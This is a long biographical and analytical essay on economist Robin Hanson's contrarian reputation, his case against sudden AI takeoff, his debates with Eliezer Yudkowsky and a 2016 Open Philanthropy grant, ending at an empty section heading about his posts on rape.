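# Robin Hanson's reputation as a contrarian and the reception of his views on AI

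## Robin Hanson, his views on AI, and how a reputation could affect them

Robin Hanson (born 1959) is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia. Since at least 2008, he has argued against the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) will suddenly outgrow human control and destroy humanity. He also has a reputation as a contrarian, meaning someone who often holds views that most informed people reject. He explains much of ordinary behaviour as signaling, which means doing or saying things partly to show others one's qualities. Some of his blog posts on sex and rape drew wide criticism. He helped to found the community that worries most about AI, and he has complained more than once that its members do not engage with his objections. Even if he is right about that, his reputation may not be the reason.

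Hanson trained in physics and the philosophy of science. In 1983 he read about some impressive AI demonstrations, concluded that machines must be getting close to human thinking, and left for Silicon Valley, where he spent nine years in AI research at Lockheed, NASA and elsewhere. He then took a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology, finishing in 1997. Much of his work since then concerns prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He was a principal architect of the first internal corporate prediction market, in 1990, and of a Pentagon project for betting on developments in the Middle East. He also coined the phrase "Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation visible across space. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of ems, which are human brains copied into software.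 *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), written with Kevin Simler, is about hidden motives. *Robin D. Hanson*, his university biography, lists 6,958 citations and more than ninety academic publications.

In November 2006, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, in February 2009, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The rationalists, a community that tries to reason better and is very concerned about AI risk, grew up around these sites and later around Scott Alexander's blog, now called Astral Codex Ten. They overlap with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and funds much of the work on AI risk.

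### What Hanson argues about AI

In late 2008, while they still shared the blog, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated foom, a scenario in which one AI project improves itself very quickly until it overpowers everyone else. This might take weeks or even hours (Haggstrom 2013). Yudkowsky thought foom likely enough to plan for, but Hanson did not. According to Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated again, live, in June 2011. Yudkowsky's institute later published both sides in full as a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*.

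A decade later, in an interview on 5 September 2019, Hanson explained his position at that point to Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' transcript, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, covers nearly every part of his case.

It begins with what he calls lumpiness: whether progress arrives in a few big pieces or in many small ones. Hanson thinks small pieces dominate almost everywhere. The most-cited papers in any academic field, mathematics included, account for a fairly small share of all its citations. The record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 is close to a smooth curve. He allowed that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, was a lump, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. If AI follows the same pattern, no project can leap far ahead of the rest on the strength of one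 discovery. (Citations are a loose proxy here. They count how often researchers mention an idea, which may have little to do with how much a machine improves because of it.)

Someone who expects foom can reply that intelligence is different because it has a simple core that nobody has found yet. Hanson answered that brains look more like a 100,000-line program in which a hundred lines account for most of the running time, so a researcher could understand those hundred lines and still be far from having the whole program. He said he would change his mind if a better overall design made a system ten or a hundred times better, since a single team could then pull far ahead, but not if it made the system only 10% better.

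Lumpiness also matters for timing. If human-level AI is 200 years off on average and waits on one discovery that could come at any moment, each year carries a 1 in 200 chance, which Hanson granted would be reason to start preparing. If it takes many small steps instead, the random variation averages out. In a simple model with *n* equal, successive steps of random (exponentially distributed) length, the total still averages 200 years, but its standard deviation is 200/√*n*, which is 200 years for one step and 20 years for a hundred. That fits Hanson's statement that the work would take perhaps 10% more or less time than expected. However, the averaging doesn't reduce uncertainty about the 200-year estimate itself, so learning that progress will come in small steps wouldn't reassure someone who thinks the remaining work might take fifteen years.

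A good deal therefore depends on his belief that human-level AI is far off. In 2012 he asked AI researchers how much progress they had seen in their own specialities and extrapolated from their answers to at least a century, possibly several. He defended that method in 2019. He knew that researchers who answer surveys tend to say 40 or 50 years, but he said they give dates about twice as distant when asked when most people will lose their jobs. He trusted a specialist's memory of twenty years on one problem over the same person's guess about AI in general. He also argued from the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out. Astonishing demonstrations had also driven earlier booms, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Similar demonstrations had led Hanson to leave physics in 1983. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written in the early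 2020s, he said of that episode, "I was quite wrong." He put his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150 and offered to bet that it would not come within thirty years.

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that he expected problems with AI to appear on a small scale first, as car crashes do, while there was still time to respond. Engineers do look for failures in advance, as when they design a nuclear plant, but they work from a concrete design, and advanced AI did not have one yet. He therefore thought most safety work was premature, and compared it to having people in the year 1000 work on nuclear war or social media addiction. He still wanted some researchers on the problem, and said a dozen might be enough, or a hundred if their work also advanced subjects such as decision theory. He objected more to how much attention AI risk took up among people who think seriously about the future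 at all, and he feared that decades of early warnings would lead the public to ignore a later, justified one.

Hanson still takes powerful AI seriously. In the same piece that gives the date of 2150, he predicted that once human-level AI is as cheap to hire as a person, the world economy could double every few months instead of about every fifteen years, because factories could then build everything they need, including workers. Many economists would find this view too wild, although rationalists consider Hanson a contrarian for being too calm about AI. A writer at Econlib, an economics site, sided with him against foom but was surprised that he would "grant the plausibility of superintelligence in the first place."

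Events since 2019 have gone against Hanson's timeline. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a programme from the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, by 2026 AI models were completing software tasks that take a human professional a full day. Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he also gives even odds that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields will follow within four years. Hanson's 2150 is a median with wide uncertainty, so no single result refutes it, and he prefers to measure progress by the share of the world's pay that goes to AI. Still, a reader in 2026 has strong reasons to reject his dates without knowing anything else about him. Readers in 2012 or 2019 had fewer, so an effect of his reputation would be easier to detect in those years.

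### Attention, credit and agreement

"Ignored" can mean several things. An idea lacks attention if people never read or answer it, credit if they use it without naming its author, and agreement if they read it and name the author but remain unpersuaded. Its uptake consists of all three, and a complaint about one is not evidence about the others.

Hanson's long debate on the podcast Doom Debates shows that an opponent can study his views closely and still mostly reject them. The host, who thinks AI is likely to end in catastrophe, explains in *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that he read nearly everything Hanson had written on AI doom and practised arguing Hanson's side beforehand. After the two-hour debate, he spent five more hours reviewing the recording and working out better replies. Few academics get that much care from an opponent. The debate changed the host's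 mind very little, and his reasons were about AI itself. Hanson measures progress by how many human jobs machines have taken over, and on that basis he put human-level AI perhaps a hundred years away, while the host tracks how many kinds of problem AI can handle and how well. Hanson also holds that culture, through which people pass on innovations, did as much as bigger brains to make humans powerful. The host thinks culture is "multiple brains passing notes" and that a superintelligent AI could do without it. He said he would lower his estimate of doom if he learned that the gap between current AI and human intelligence was fifty years or more, as Hanson seemed to believe.

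Agreement with Hanson is harder to detect when people don't credit him. He remarked in 2019 that more people had distanced themselves from the foom scenario over the years. If he was right, part of the community had moved towards his 2008 conclusion. His arguments may have persuaded them without earning him credit, or they may have changed their minds for other reasons. His impression alone can't settle which, and he was hardly a neutral observer.

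"I get very little engagement," Hanson told AI Impacts near the end of the interview. By his account, Yudkowsky and others debated him early on, stopped answering critics once they had funding and recognition, and afterwards hurried to respond only when some high-status person made a careless remark about AI. He had, however, received some engagement. Earlier in the interview he described a recent exchange in which he criticised a post by Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, and Christiano replied that he had been misread. The interview itself also involved two researchers questioning Hanson at length about his views. His complaint is more accurate if it means that nobody kept a conversation going, which is roughly how he put it when he said the criticisms had "just been sitting and waiting."

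### Three explanations

If Hanson's views on AI got less uptake than their quality deserved, or than he expected, one possible cause is a reputation discount, in which people gave his claims less weight because they were his, regardless of the quality of the argument. They may have doubted his judgement. If someone would defend a startling thesis almost as readily when it is false as when it is true, his defence of it is weak evidence that it is true, and it is sensible for listeners to take this into account. The discount should be smaller where they can check the reasoning directly. Anyone can look up whether a few papers collect most of the citations in a field, whereas how much work remains before human-level AI is a matter of judgement, so it is more reasonable to consider who is making the claim.

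A discount could also come from embarrassment. Someone who finds Hanson's argument sound may still prefer not to cite him, fund him or share a stage with him because of what he has written about sex. He would lose credit and invitations more than agreement, and the people responsible would have little reason to say so. The best evidence for either kind of discount is therefore a comparison showing that he was treated worse after a scandal though his arguments hadn't changed, or that the same argument was received more warmly when someone with a less controversial reputation made it. Open statements that he is not worth reading would also be evidence, but people seldom write them down.

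Another possibility is that people considered the arguments and found them unconvincing. Their replies would then attack a particular premise, as the Doom Debates host did. These critics would clearly have read Hanson, and would treat other authors' versions of the same argument no better. A critic who dismissed Hanson on AI while relying on his work on prediction markets would fit this explanation very well, since a general distrust of him should extend to both. But a reader who expects Hanson to be wrong will find flaws faster and try less hard to fix them. Objections on the merits are therefore good evidence that the merits mattered, though they cannot rule out that his reputation also contributed to the rejection.

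The most mundane explanation is drift, meaning that the field grew and its new members had other things to read. This had already begun by 2019, when Bergal told Hanson that many of the people AI Impacts had been interviewing expected advanced AI to resemble existing machine-learning systems and wanted to study those, for example by working out what goes on inside them. A newcomer with that programme did not need to reject Hanson's case against foom and could ignore the whole debate, including Yudkowsky's side. Hanson's interests have moved as well. Of the twelve posts that Hanson (2026) put on his blog between 18 September and 26 October, one had AI in its title, and most were about morality and how cultures change. If drift is the main explanation, other writers from 2008 who stayed with the old questions should have lost attention at a similar rate, without hostility and without a sudden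 change at the time of a scandal. People should also still turn to Hanson when he writes about something they are working on. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a 2026 issue of a weekly newsletter that appears on LessWrong, is a small example of this. It quoted Hanson's estimates of how many American voters will consult a chatbot in 2028 and called them reasonable.

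## What Hanson says about contrarians and signaling, and how it applies to him

Hanson has written a good deal about when to believe contrarians, and most of it is unflattering to them. His theory of signaling also gives reasons to distrust opinions in general, including his own. Readers deciding how far to discount his views on AI can therefore start from standards he proposed himself.

### Signaling and hidden motives

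The theory comes from *The Elephant in the Brain*. Hanson explained it to his colleague Tyler Cowen in February 2018 on Cowen's podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*, in the episode "Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception". He said that in many areas of life, people give one reason for what they do but are usually pursuing something more selfish, and that they are often showing off. For example, they say they go to school to learn or to the doctor to get well, and they mostly believe it.

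Hanson's example of signaling gone wrong was medicine. People buy medical care for others, and press them to get it, partly to show that they care. Neither the patient nor anyone watching knows much about which treatments work, so a useless treatment shows as much care as a useful one, and the giver has little reason to learn the difference. If the audience knew more, only treatments that worked would impress it. Hanson's complaint was about ignorant audiences: "We're impressing people who can be impressed by things that are stupid." He did not want to tax or discourage signaling itself, since he thinks nearly everything people do involves some of it.

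Hanson uses the word "signaling" broadly. A Bloomberg View writer's blog post, *"Signaling" isn't about signaling* (2015), quotes his definition. A message counts as signaling if the sender doesn't convey it mainly through the literal meaning of words, nobody can verify it easily or soon, it is mainly about the sender, and it concerns a quality of which more is better, such as ability or loyalty to particular allies. Senders want others to rate them as high as possible, but the others want an accurate rating, so senders have to show the quality rather than just claim it.

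Under this definition, people can signal without knowing it. When Cowen asked for a quick estimate of how much human behaviour comes down to signaling, Hanson said "well over 90 percent" in a rich society. The economist Bryan Caplan then asked from the audience what the share would be if only conscious signaling counted, and Hanson cut it to perhaps 30% or less. Both figures are rough estimates, but the gap between them means that Hanson considers most signaling unconscious, so accusing someone of signaling in his sense does not usually imply that they are insincere.

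### Turning the theory on its author

*The Elephant in the Brain* has a chapter on conversation. Hanson told Cowen that people talk as if they were exchanging useful information, but more plausibly they are showing off a "backpack of tools and skills." If so, the same should be true of blog posts and forecasts. People can show cleverness with an original opinion and independence with an unpopular one, whether or not those opinions are correct.

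Hanson readily draws this conclusion about other people. He told Cowen that the podcast's opening question showed the audience "an unusual perspective on things." He feared that a community built around rationality would collect signs of being smarter than everyone else, such as knowing Bayes's theorem. He even said that many people favour prediction markets, the cause he has worked on for decades, in order to side with truth against liars, but don't want to trade in the markets or look at the prices.

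Hanson has also applied his ideas about signaling to contrarians. In *Prefer Contrarian Questions*, a post he wrote while working on ems, he said that people who defend authorities against heretics show their willingness to conform and gain status by association, while contrarians bond with fellow dissenters and hope for glory if their view later becomes standard. In *You May Be a Contrarian, but That Doesn't Necessarily Make You Correct*, he counted himself among those who are "especially eager" to find conventional wisdom wrong, and warned that such people will overestimate how often it is. He added that they like to point out that others aren't trying very hard to be accurate, but this helps their case only if they try harder themselves, and being contrarian is not much evidence that they do.

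Asked what offends him deep down, Hanson told Cowen that he tries to do certain things for high motives, and that other people pretend to do them and "get just as much credit as me." He called this feeling relatively selfish. His later complaints about not getting credit on AI may be true, but his desire for credit is a reason to check them against the record, since he will probably notice missing citations more than the ones he received.

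The theory is a weak argument against his views on AI, though, because it applies to both sides. Someone who warns that AI will kill everyone can also be showing intelligence, independence and loyalty to a community, so the theory alone gives no reason to discount Hanson more than Yudkowsky. Hanson also told Cowen that he was describing "the middle of the distribution", the typical motive behind a behaviour, and had not tried to explain how people differ. Even if he is entirely right about motives, his theory can't establish how much he shows off compared with other economists.

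The medicine example suggests a better test, which is whether his audience can check his claims. A speaker who wants to impress people who can spot mistakes has to avoid making them, but an interesting thesis may be enough for people who can't. Long-range forecasts are about the worst case, because nobody listening in 2019 could check a median date of 2150 or a prediction of extinction. Hanson's offer to bet on his dates counts in his favour, because he would lose money if he were wrong, although a thirty-year bet gives slow feedback.

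Hanson once listed signs that a person's opinions serve more to show loyalty and ability than to estimate truth, and Farnam Street's *Opinion Warning Signs* reprints them. One sign is finding it hard to be enthusiastic about an idea until you know that others oppose it, which is close to how he describes himself. Another is failing to become more interested in a topic on learning that it is important and neglected. That one doesn't fit him, since he wrote a book about ems when almost nobody else was working on them.

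### His rules for contrarians

Hanson's caution about contrarians comes partly from a mathematical theory of disagreement that he helped develop. He summarised it in *On Disagreement, Again* (2022), one of the essays Panickssery collected in *Our Thinking*. Suppose two rational people would have the same expectations if neither knew anything, and each takes seriously what the other says. Then they can't both know which way their opinions will differ. One of them can't say, "I expect your next estimate of the chance of rain to be higher than mine", because anyone who expected that should already have raised their own estimate. If two people knowingly keep disagreeing, at least one of them is not listening enough.

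One side in a dispute can sometimes be confident that it is right, as when Hanson's wife wakes him to say that he is snoring and he denies it half asleep. But most people in a dispute think they are the one who is awake. Hanson therefore proposed checking whether you reliably defer to people who do better than you on your own tests of intelligence and knowledge. If you don't, you are probably stubborn, and he thought that even the best thinkers defer less than they should. He and Yudkowsky still disagreed about foom after two debates, so on this theory at least one of them was being stubborn, though we can't tell from the theory which one.

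In *Prefer Contrarian Questions*, Hanson advises people to ask unusual questions but answer them conventionally. Academics crowd around recently published topics and prefer those that let them display difficult methods, while popular writers prefer topics that flatter their readers. An important question can therefore be neglected for reasons unrelated to its importance, and someone who takes it up need not think the experts are wrong about anything else. When answering such questions, Hanson said, contrarians should use standard assumptions and take disagreement very seriously, even from people who have studied the question less. His example was his own work on ems, a subject that hardly anyone studied but on which he tried to use ordinary methods.

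Hanson doesn't always choose his questions in a contrarian way. In *Contrarian like a conformist*, Caplan (2005) quoted his account of choosing a book topic. Hanson emailed ten proposals to friends, family and associates, scored the 56 replies, and tried four ways of weighting them. All four put a book on disagreement slightly ahead of one on betting markets, "and so that is what I will do." Neither of the two books he eventually published is about disagreement.

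*Best Case Contrarians* starts from the observation that when many people estimate something like the chance of rain, the median estimate is the most accurate over many such questions, and accuracy falls towards the extremes. A contrarian therefore needs some reason to be an exception. Hanson illustrated the best reason he could find with salmon, which swim up dangerous rivers to mate. If one salmon at the river mouth proposed that they all mate there instead, the others should be suspicious, because a weak salmon that couldn't survive the trip would have the most to gain. But a salmon might also propose this because it is good at judging mates without the test of the river, or because it sees more clearly that the whole group is caught in a harmful custom. On this account, such contrarians are better at seeing when a group is going wrong together, though no better than others at finding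 truth in general. Their attempts to lead others away may be worth making even if most fail, provided that success would bring enough benefit.

He was more confident in *How to be a usually right contrarian*, a post from around mid-2026, where he recommended learning the main results of many fields and looking for contradictions between them. He argued that since established results are usually correct, a person who works out which field is right will usually be right too. That person will still look contrarian, because the other field often refuses to accept the correction. *Three Kinds of Contrarian* contrasted this approach with embracing "contrary vibes", which meant opposing received opinion on intuition, without analysis. Hanson thought this sometimes leads to wisdom but more often to error, and that a person who goes along with prestigious opinion will do better.

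### His views on AI by his own rules

Hanson's case against foom follows these rules fairly well, at least from an economist's point of view. The question was unusual, since few academics in 2008 were asking what would happen once machines could improve themselves. He answered that progress would be gradual, and supported this with the kind of evidence economists use to study innovation. Rationalists were already asking the question, and among them it was his answer that was unusual. Whether he kept to his rule therefore depends on which group had the better claim to be the experts, which was a large part of his dispute with Yudkowsky. Hanson thinks rationalists went wrong on AI risk by trusting new concepts from their own thinkers over tested ones from biology, economics and the study of culture.

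Looking for contradictions between fields works less well here. It needs two fields with established results, and in 2008 the theory of self-improving AI had none to set against economics. It also needs a way to tell which field applies. Hanson wrote that this "often isn't that hard", and a commenter on his post asked what feedback he has that he is right, "rather than just wrong while believing you're right." That is a fair question about AI in particular, because economics alone can't decide between Hanson and someone who expects foom. Someone who expects foom can say that the record of past innovation covers only human inventors and is a poor guide to a world where machines invent. Hanson can reply that people have often thought their own new technology was the exception.

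Hanson's forecasts of when AI will arrive follow his own advice to contrarians least. He set aside the dates that AI researchers gave in surveys and preferred his own, much later one, though *Prefer Contrarian Questions* advises against overruling specialists on answers.

The salmon defence doesn't support forecasts of dates either, because being right to challenge a crowd doesn't make a forecast more accurate. It can justify urging people to try something different, as Hanson did when he objected to how much attention AI risk received, since the attempt might be worthwhile even if it probably failed.

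When Hanson listed the successes of his method in 2026, he named his two books, prediction markets, "grabby aliens" (a model of civilisations that expand rapidly through space) and "cultural drift" (his current work on how cultures change for the worse). He left out his scepticism about AI risk, although one of the two books is *The Age of Em*. He may regard the AI dispute as unsettled, or the list may just be short. He still writes about the subject. In September 2026 he published a post called "Don't Other AIs", which fits his view that people fear AI largely because it is different from them.

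### How large a discount is reasonable

In *Contrarian Excuses*, Hanson accepts that contrarian views are less accurate on average. He says neutral outsiders should give most of them a lower probability than standard views, though perhaps still high enough to justify looking further. He argues that a contrarian who wants more credence than that should point to some outside sign that people like him tend to be right.

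An example with invented numbers shows how such a discount works. Suppose a reader gives a surprising claim a 10% chance of being true before hearing anyone defend it. A habitual contrarian then asserts it. He asserts claims of this kind 60% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false. By Bayes's theorem, the reader's new probability is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18%.

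Now suppose a more careful person makes the claim, someone who also asserts 60% of such claims when they are true but only 6% when they are false. The probability that the claim is true becomes 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.054), or about 53%. Since both people assert true claims equally often, the careful one is more persuasive only because he is less likely to assert false ones.

So the reader has good reason to give the contrarian's word less weight, even without disliking him or thinking him dishonest. But his word still raises the probability that the claim is right from 10% to 18%. If the claim is about whether AI might destroy humanity, an 18% chance seems worth an afternoon's reading. This discount is therefore a better reason for withholding agreement from Hanson than for not reading him, unless the reader has many equally promising claims from other people to read.

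This changes when the contrarian gives an argument. Suppose he points to something the reader can check, which would hold in 90% of cases where his claim is true and 10% of cases where it is false. If the reader finds that it holds, the probability that the claim is true rises from 10% to 50%. The reader is now relying on the fact, so it no longer matters how often the contrarian asserts false things.

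However, a clever contrarian can choose which facts to mention. Suppose he looked in five independent places for such a fact and reported only a success. If the claim is true, he will almost certainly find one, but if it is false, he will still find one about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). A reader who checks that single fact and knows how he searched should be only about 21% confident in the claim. Even though the fact is accurate and the reader verified it, it supports the claim little more than his word alone would. The reader can ask what else he looked at, or look for counterexamples. With Hanson's smooth record of locomotive speeds, for instance, a reader could look for technologies that improved in sudden jumps. That takes more work than checking the locomotives, but the reader is still judging the argument rather than Hanson himself.

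Anyone who discounts the views of contrarians in general would also have to discount Yudkowsky's. *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), Hanson's review of a book in which Yudkowsky defends trusting one's own judgement over that of experts, calls Yudkowsky "even more contrarian than I." The blog post *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* also mentions them together, citing Yudkowsky on dieting and Hanson on medicine. Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky thinks he and his associates are entitled to disagree with experts because they care more about the truth, and remarked that people on many sides of many disputes say the same. Rationalists who found Yudkowsky persuasive on AI and Hanson unpersuasive can't have been discounting all contrarians. They may have had a more specific objection to Hanson, or they may have thought Yudkowsky had the better arguments.

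## The 2016 Open Philanthropy grant for his AI research

In June 2016 Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of AI safety work, awarded Hanson a three-year grant for his AI research. It had interviewed him in April. It published much of its reasoning for the grant and said openly that it did not share all his views. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was then a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

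### The April 2016 conversation

On 20 April Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, and Alexander Berger, a programme officer, asked Hanson why he doubted "hard takeoff", another name for foom. According to the meeting notes, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he was arguing against a view that Open Philanthropy had formed partly from talking to AI researchers. It saw some possibility that a few more advances, each about as important as deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks), would lead to AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in crucial ways.

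In Hanson's restatement, the human brain relies on a fairly small number of algorithms or large design features. One new insight into them could therefore improve AI greatly and make the next insight easier to find, so a handful of insights might take AI past humans in many fields. Some people conclude from this that a hard takeoff is likely.

Hanson rejected the first link. He thought the brain has many modules with different structures and uses several of them even for a single task, so improving one module does little for the whole. Suppose overall performance is the average of four equally important modules. Doubling the performance of one would raise the total by 25%, but with a thousand modules it would raise the total by only 0.1%. In a list of reasons from *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser quotes on his website, Hanson adds that people are bad at most mental tasks that did not matter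 to their ancestors. That is what one would expect if the brain were a collection of specialised tools.

Open Philanthropy found a different version of the scenario more plausible, in which a few insights might let an AI learn very quickly how to improve itself in many areas, rather than directly improving its performance in them. The finished system could then be as complicated as Hanson believed the brain to be, even though a small set of learning algorithms had produced all the complexity. In the example above, a better way of learning might double the performance of all thousand modules at once, which would double the total.

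Counting the brain's modules can't settle this disagreement, which is about how the modules came about. The notes contain no direct reply from Hanson, and the closest is his advice to use ordinary software as the benchmark. He said that unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to be different, people should look at how widely single insights have applied over the past half-century of software, and how much of an advantage they gave to those who had them.

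Much of the rest of his case came from economics. An innovation can let a firm dominate its own industry, but not outcompete every other firm in the world. Google's advances in software, for example, gave it a large lead in its industry but left it a small part of the world economy. Hanson thought intelligence is probably divided up in a similar way. The comparison depends on that assumption, however, and people who expect a hard takeoff think general intelligence is the one innovation that would apply in every industry.

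He also said that economic models sometimes contain quantities that could, in theory, reinforce each other and produce explosive growth, but that this rarely happens in practice. Computer scientists may therefore find hard takeoff more plausible than economists do. Hanson did not rule out a massive rise in growth rates in the near future, but he doubted that a single superintelligent AI would cause it.

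Finally, he argued that rivals usually catch up. Early humans gained a decisive advantage over other species, which couldn't copy human innovations or trade for them. The first farmers and the first industrial nations gained a large advantage but not a decisive one, because other groups copied them or traded with them. Even when Europeans were the best innovators, they needed things from the rest of the world, and their innovations spread. Hard takeoff therefore requires an AI that can reach its goals without cooperating with anyone. This is a good argument if takeoff lasts for years, but rivals would have little time to copy anything if it took days. The argument therefore depends on Hanson's earlier one that progress will be gradual.

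Hanson conceded that if culture made humans powerful, as he believes and Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success*, then a large and varied community of AIs that communicate with one another might advance faster for a similar reason. But he pointed out that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily.

### What the grant paid for

The award followed in June. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* lists a total of $277,435 over three years, including $12,910 added in July 2017, when the university raised its charge for releasing Hanson from teaching. Hanson was to assume that human-level AI would come from the steady accumulation of software tools, with costs and benefits like those of past software, and that no single group, firm or state would control it. He would then work out how this would affect society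 during and after the change.

George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, dated May 2015, is an earlier proposal for the same project, addressed to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The institute evidently had not funded it by June 2016, because Hanson wrote in *AI As Software Grant*, his announcement of the Open Philanthropy award, that he had "never had support for my futurist work", including the years he spent on *The Age of Em*. There is no public explanation of what happened to the first application, so its apparent failure isn't evidence that Hanson's reputation hurt his chances of funding.

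According to the university's budget, the original award covered a quarter of Hanson's time during the academic year and half his time in the summer, which came to about $106,000 in salary over the three years. Another $93,000 was for an assistant's wages. Hanson would spend the first year collecting models of what it costs to write, test and adapt software, the second using them to describe AI systems close to human level, and the third publishing and giving talks.

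He planned to work mostly without formal models, as he had in *The Age of Em*, because he thought a broad survey would find the most important considerations sooner. He also expected to say more about the transition than he had in that book, because the effects of AI should build up gradually and be easier to forecast. AI is already worth a lot below the human level, whereas a partial brain emulation is worth very little, so ems would arrive abruptly.

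In his announcement, Hanson challenged anyone who thought that the software that eventually takes over nearly all jobs would differ in foreseeable ways from the software of the past seventy years. He asked them to describe the difference in terms familiar to software engineers or economists, and promised to try to stretch his analysis to cover the most common answers. One commenter quickly objected that economists treat present software as capital, like a machine, but would count a full AI as labour, so Hanson would need a theory for everything in between.

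### The funder's reasons and doubts

Open Philanthropy considered *The Age of Em* a thoughtful analysis of what might happen if brain emulations came about, though it did not agree with all the book's claims and predictions. It expected Hanson's work on AI to be similarly thoughtful. It described him as knowledgeable about economics, AI and futurism and as "a particularly original thinker". He had a plan ready, and Open Philanthropy believed he would turn to other research if nobody funded the AI project. It did not think his scenario was necessarily the most likely one, but hoped that his data and analysis would be useful anyway and that other people would study other scenarios in the same way.

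Open Philanthropy wanted many possible futures analysed, so Hanson's originality was a reason to fund him. It only had to think his scenario was worth working out, and it gave him attention and credit without agreeing with him.

Open Philanthropy's main concern was that, in hindsight, the scenario might look foreseeably very unlikely, for example because advanced AI turned out to be very different from other software. To a large extent, AI has turned out that way. Today's leading systems get most of their abilities from general training methods applied to huge amounts of data, which is closer to what Open Philanthropy suggested to Hanson in April 2016 than to engineers adding one tool after another. The assumption that no single actor would be in control has held up better, since several companies still compete to build the best models.

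The grant page lists no concern about Hanson's reputation. His blog post comparing cuckoldry to rape was more than five years old by then, so anyone who looked into his background could have found it. The omission is weak evidence, because Hanson reviewed the page before publication and a funder would be unlikely to raise such a worry there. The grant itself is better evidence. Whatever the staff thought of the post, it did not stop them from publicly giving him more than a quarter of a million dollars. If embarrassment had been keeping AI safety funders away from Hanson in 2016, this is the kind of association they should have avoided. (The cancellation of his Munich talk came in 2020, after the grant's planned end, so the case can't show how the same funder would have treated him later.)

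Open Philanthropy also did not treat Hanson as a special case. In November 2016 it recommended $199,000 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to work on AI scenarios and their social effects (*Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts*, 2016). It also gave $500,000 to Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, despite serious doubts about the institute's research. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to support people on both sides of the old foom debate without being convinced by either.

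### What came of it

The book on AI as software has not appeared. Hanson had written in his proposal only that he "may even write a book", and the funder said that "ideally" the research would end in one. When AI Impacts interviewed him in September 2019, a little over three months after the planned end of the grant, he did not mention such a book. He suggested that somebody write a book with twenty chapters on different futures, only one of which would cover AI risk.

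Hanson told AI Impacts that he had spent "the last few years" on data about the automation of American jobs. He and Keller Scholl released a paper from this work in December 2019 and later published it in *Economics Letters*. Hanson's two blog posts about the paper don't mention Open Philanthropy, but given the dates and the subject, the grant probably paid for at least part of the work.

In the paper, Hanson and Scholl examined whether an automation revolution had already begun, as many journalists and consultants were claiming. In *Automation*, the earlier of the two posts, Hanson explained that they had used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of job were between 1999 and 2019, along with data on 153 other features of those jobs. If deep learning had started a revolution, automation should have risen faster than before and spread to different kinds of work.

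They found neither. Twenty-five features together predicted more than half of the variation in how automated jobs were, and the best predictors did not change over the twenty years. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which suggests old-fashioned machinery more than AI. Jobs that became more automated showed no corresponding change in pay or employment. Hanson and Scholl also tested two measures other researchers had built to forecast which jobs would soon be automated. Both matched past automation, but Hanson reported in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that they stopped matching it once the analysis included the twenty-five features.

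Hanson acknowledged that the experts' standards might have drifted. If people in 2019 expected more of a "highly automated" job than people in 1999 did, a large increase in automation might not show up in the ratings. He also told AI Impacts that the data do not separate AI from other kinds of automation, most of which have nothing to do with AI research. The paper is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI had already transformed the labour market by 2019, but much weaker evidence about foom, which would be a sudden break from the previous trend. In May 2025 Hanson added a note that, according to Scholl, five more years of data made little difference. Those years would end around 2024, before AI models could do a full day of professional software work.

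Hanson said the paper had received "zero media attention" by the time the journal published it. He thought the media cover hype and ignore corrections unless someone prestigious enough makes them. That would be a reputation effect, but it would come from his not being famous enough and would involve journalists rather than rationalists. Editors may also have seen little news in a finding that nothing had changed.

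Hanson wrote about AI risk on his blog during the same period. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists two posts from the last months of the grant. In February 2019, Hanson wrote about how lumpy progress in AI services would be, and in April he published the criticism of Paul Christiano that led to their short exchange. It is unclear whether he wrote either post as part of the funded project.

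Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether Hanson had found an assistant, how far the book had got and whether the work seemed useful. Its page still listed those questions in 2025, without answers. There is no known public follow-up report or renewal. Hanson may never have asked for more funding. If Open Philanthropy chose not to renew the grant, the missing book or the shift towards deep learning would be enough to explain the decision.

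The grant makes Hanson's 2019 complaint about a lack of engagement look somewhat one-sided, since a leading supporter of AI safety work had recently funded him for three years. But funding his research is not the same as responding to it, and there is no public record of the funder discussing his results with him. The project also gave his opponents little to respond to. He never published a book of his analysis of AI as software, so they could hardly accept or reject it, and those who expected a sudden jump later did not need to answer a paper on job automation up to 2019.

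## His posts on rape and sexual inequality, and the Munich talk cancelled in 2020

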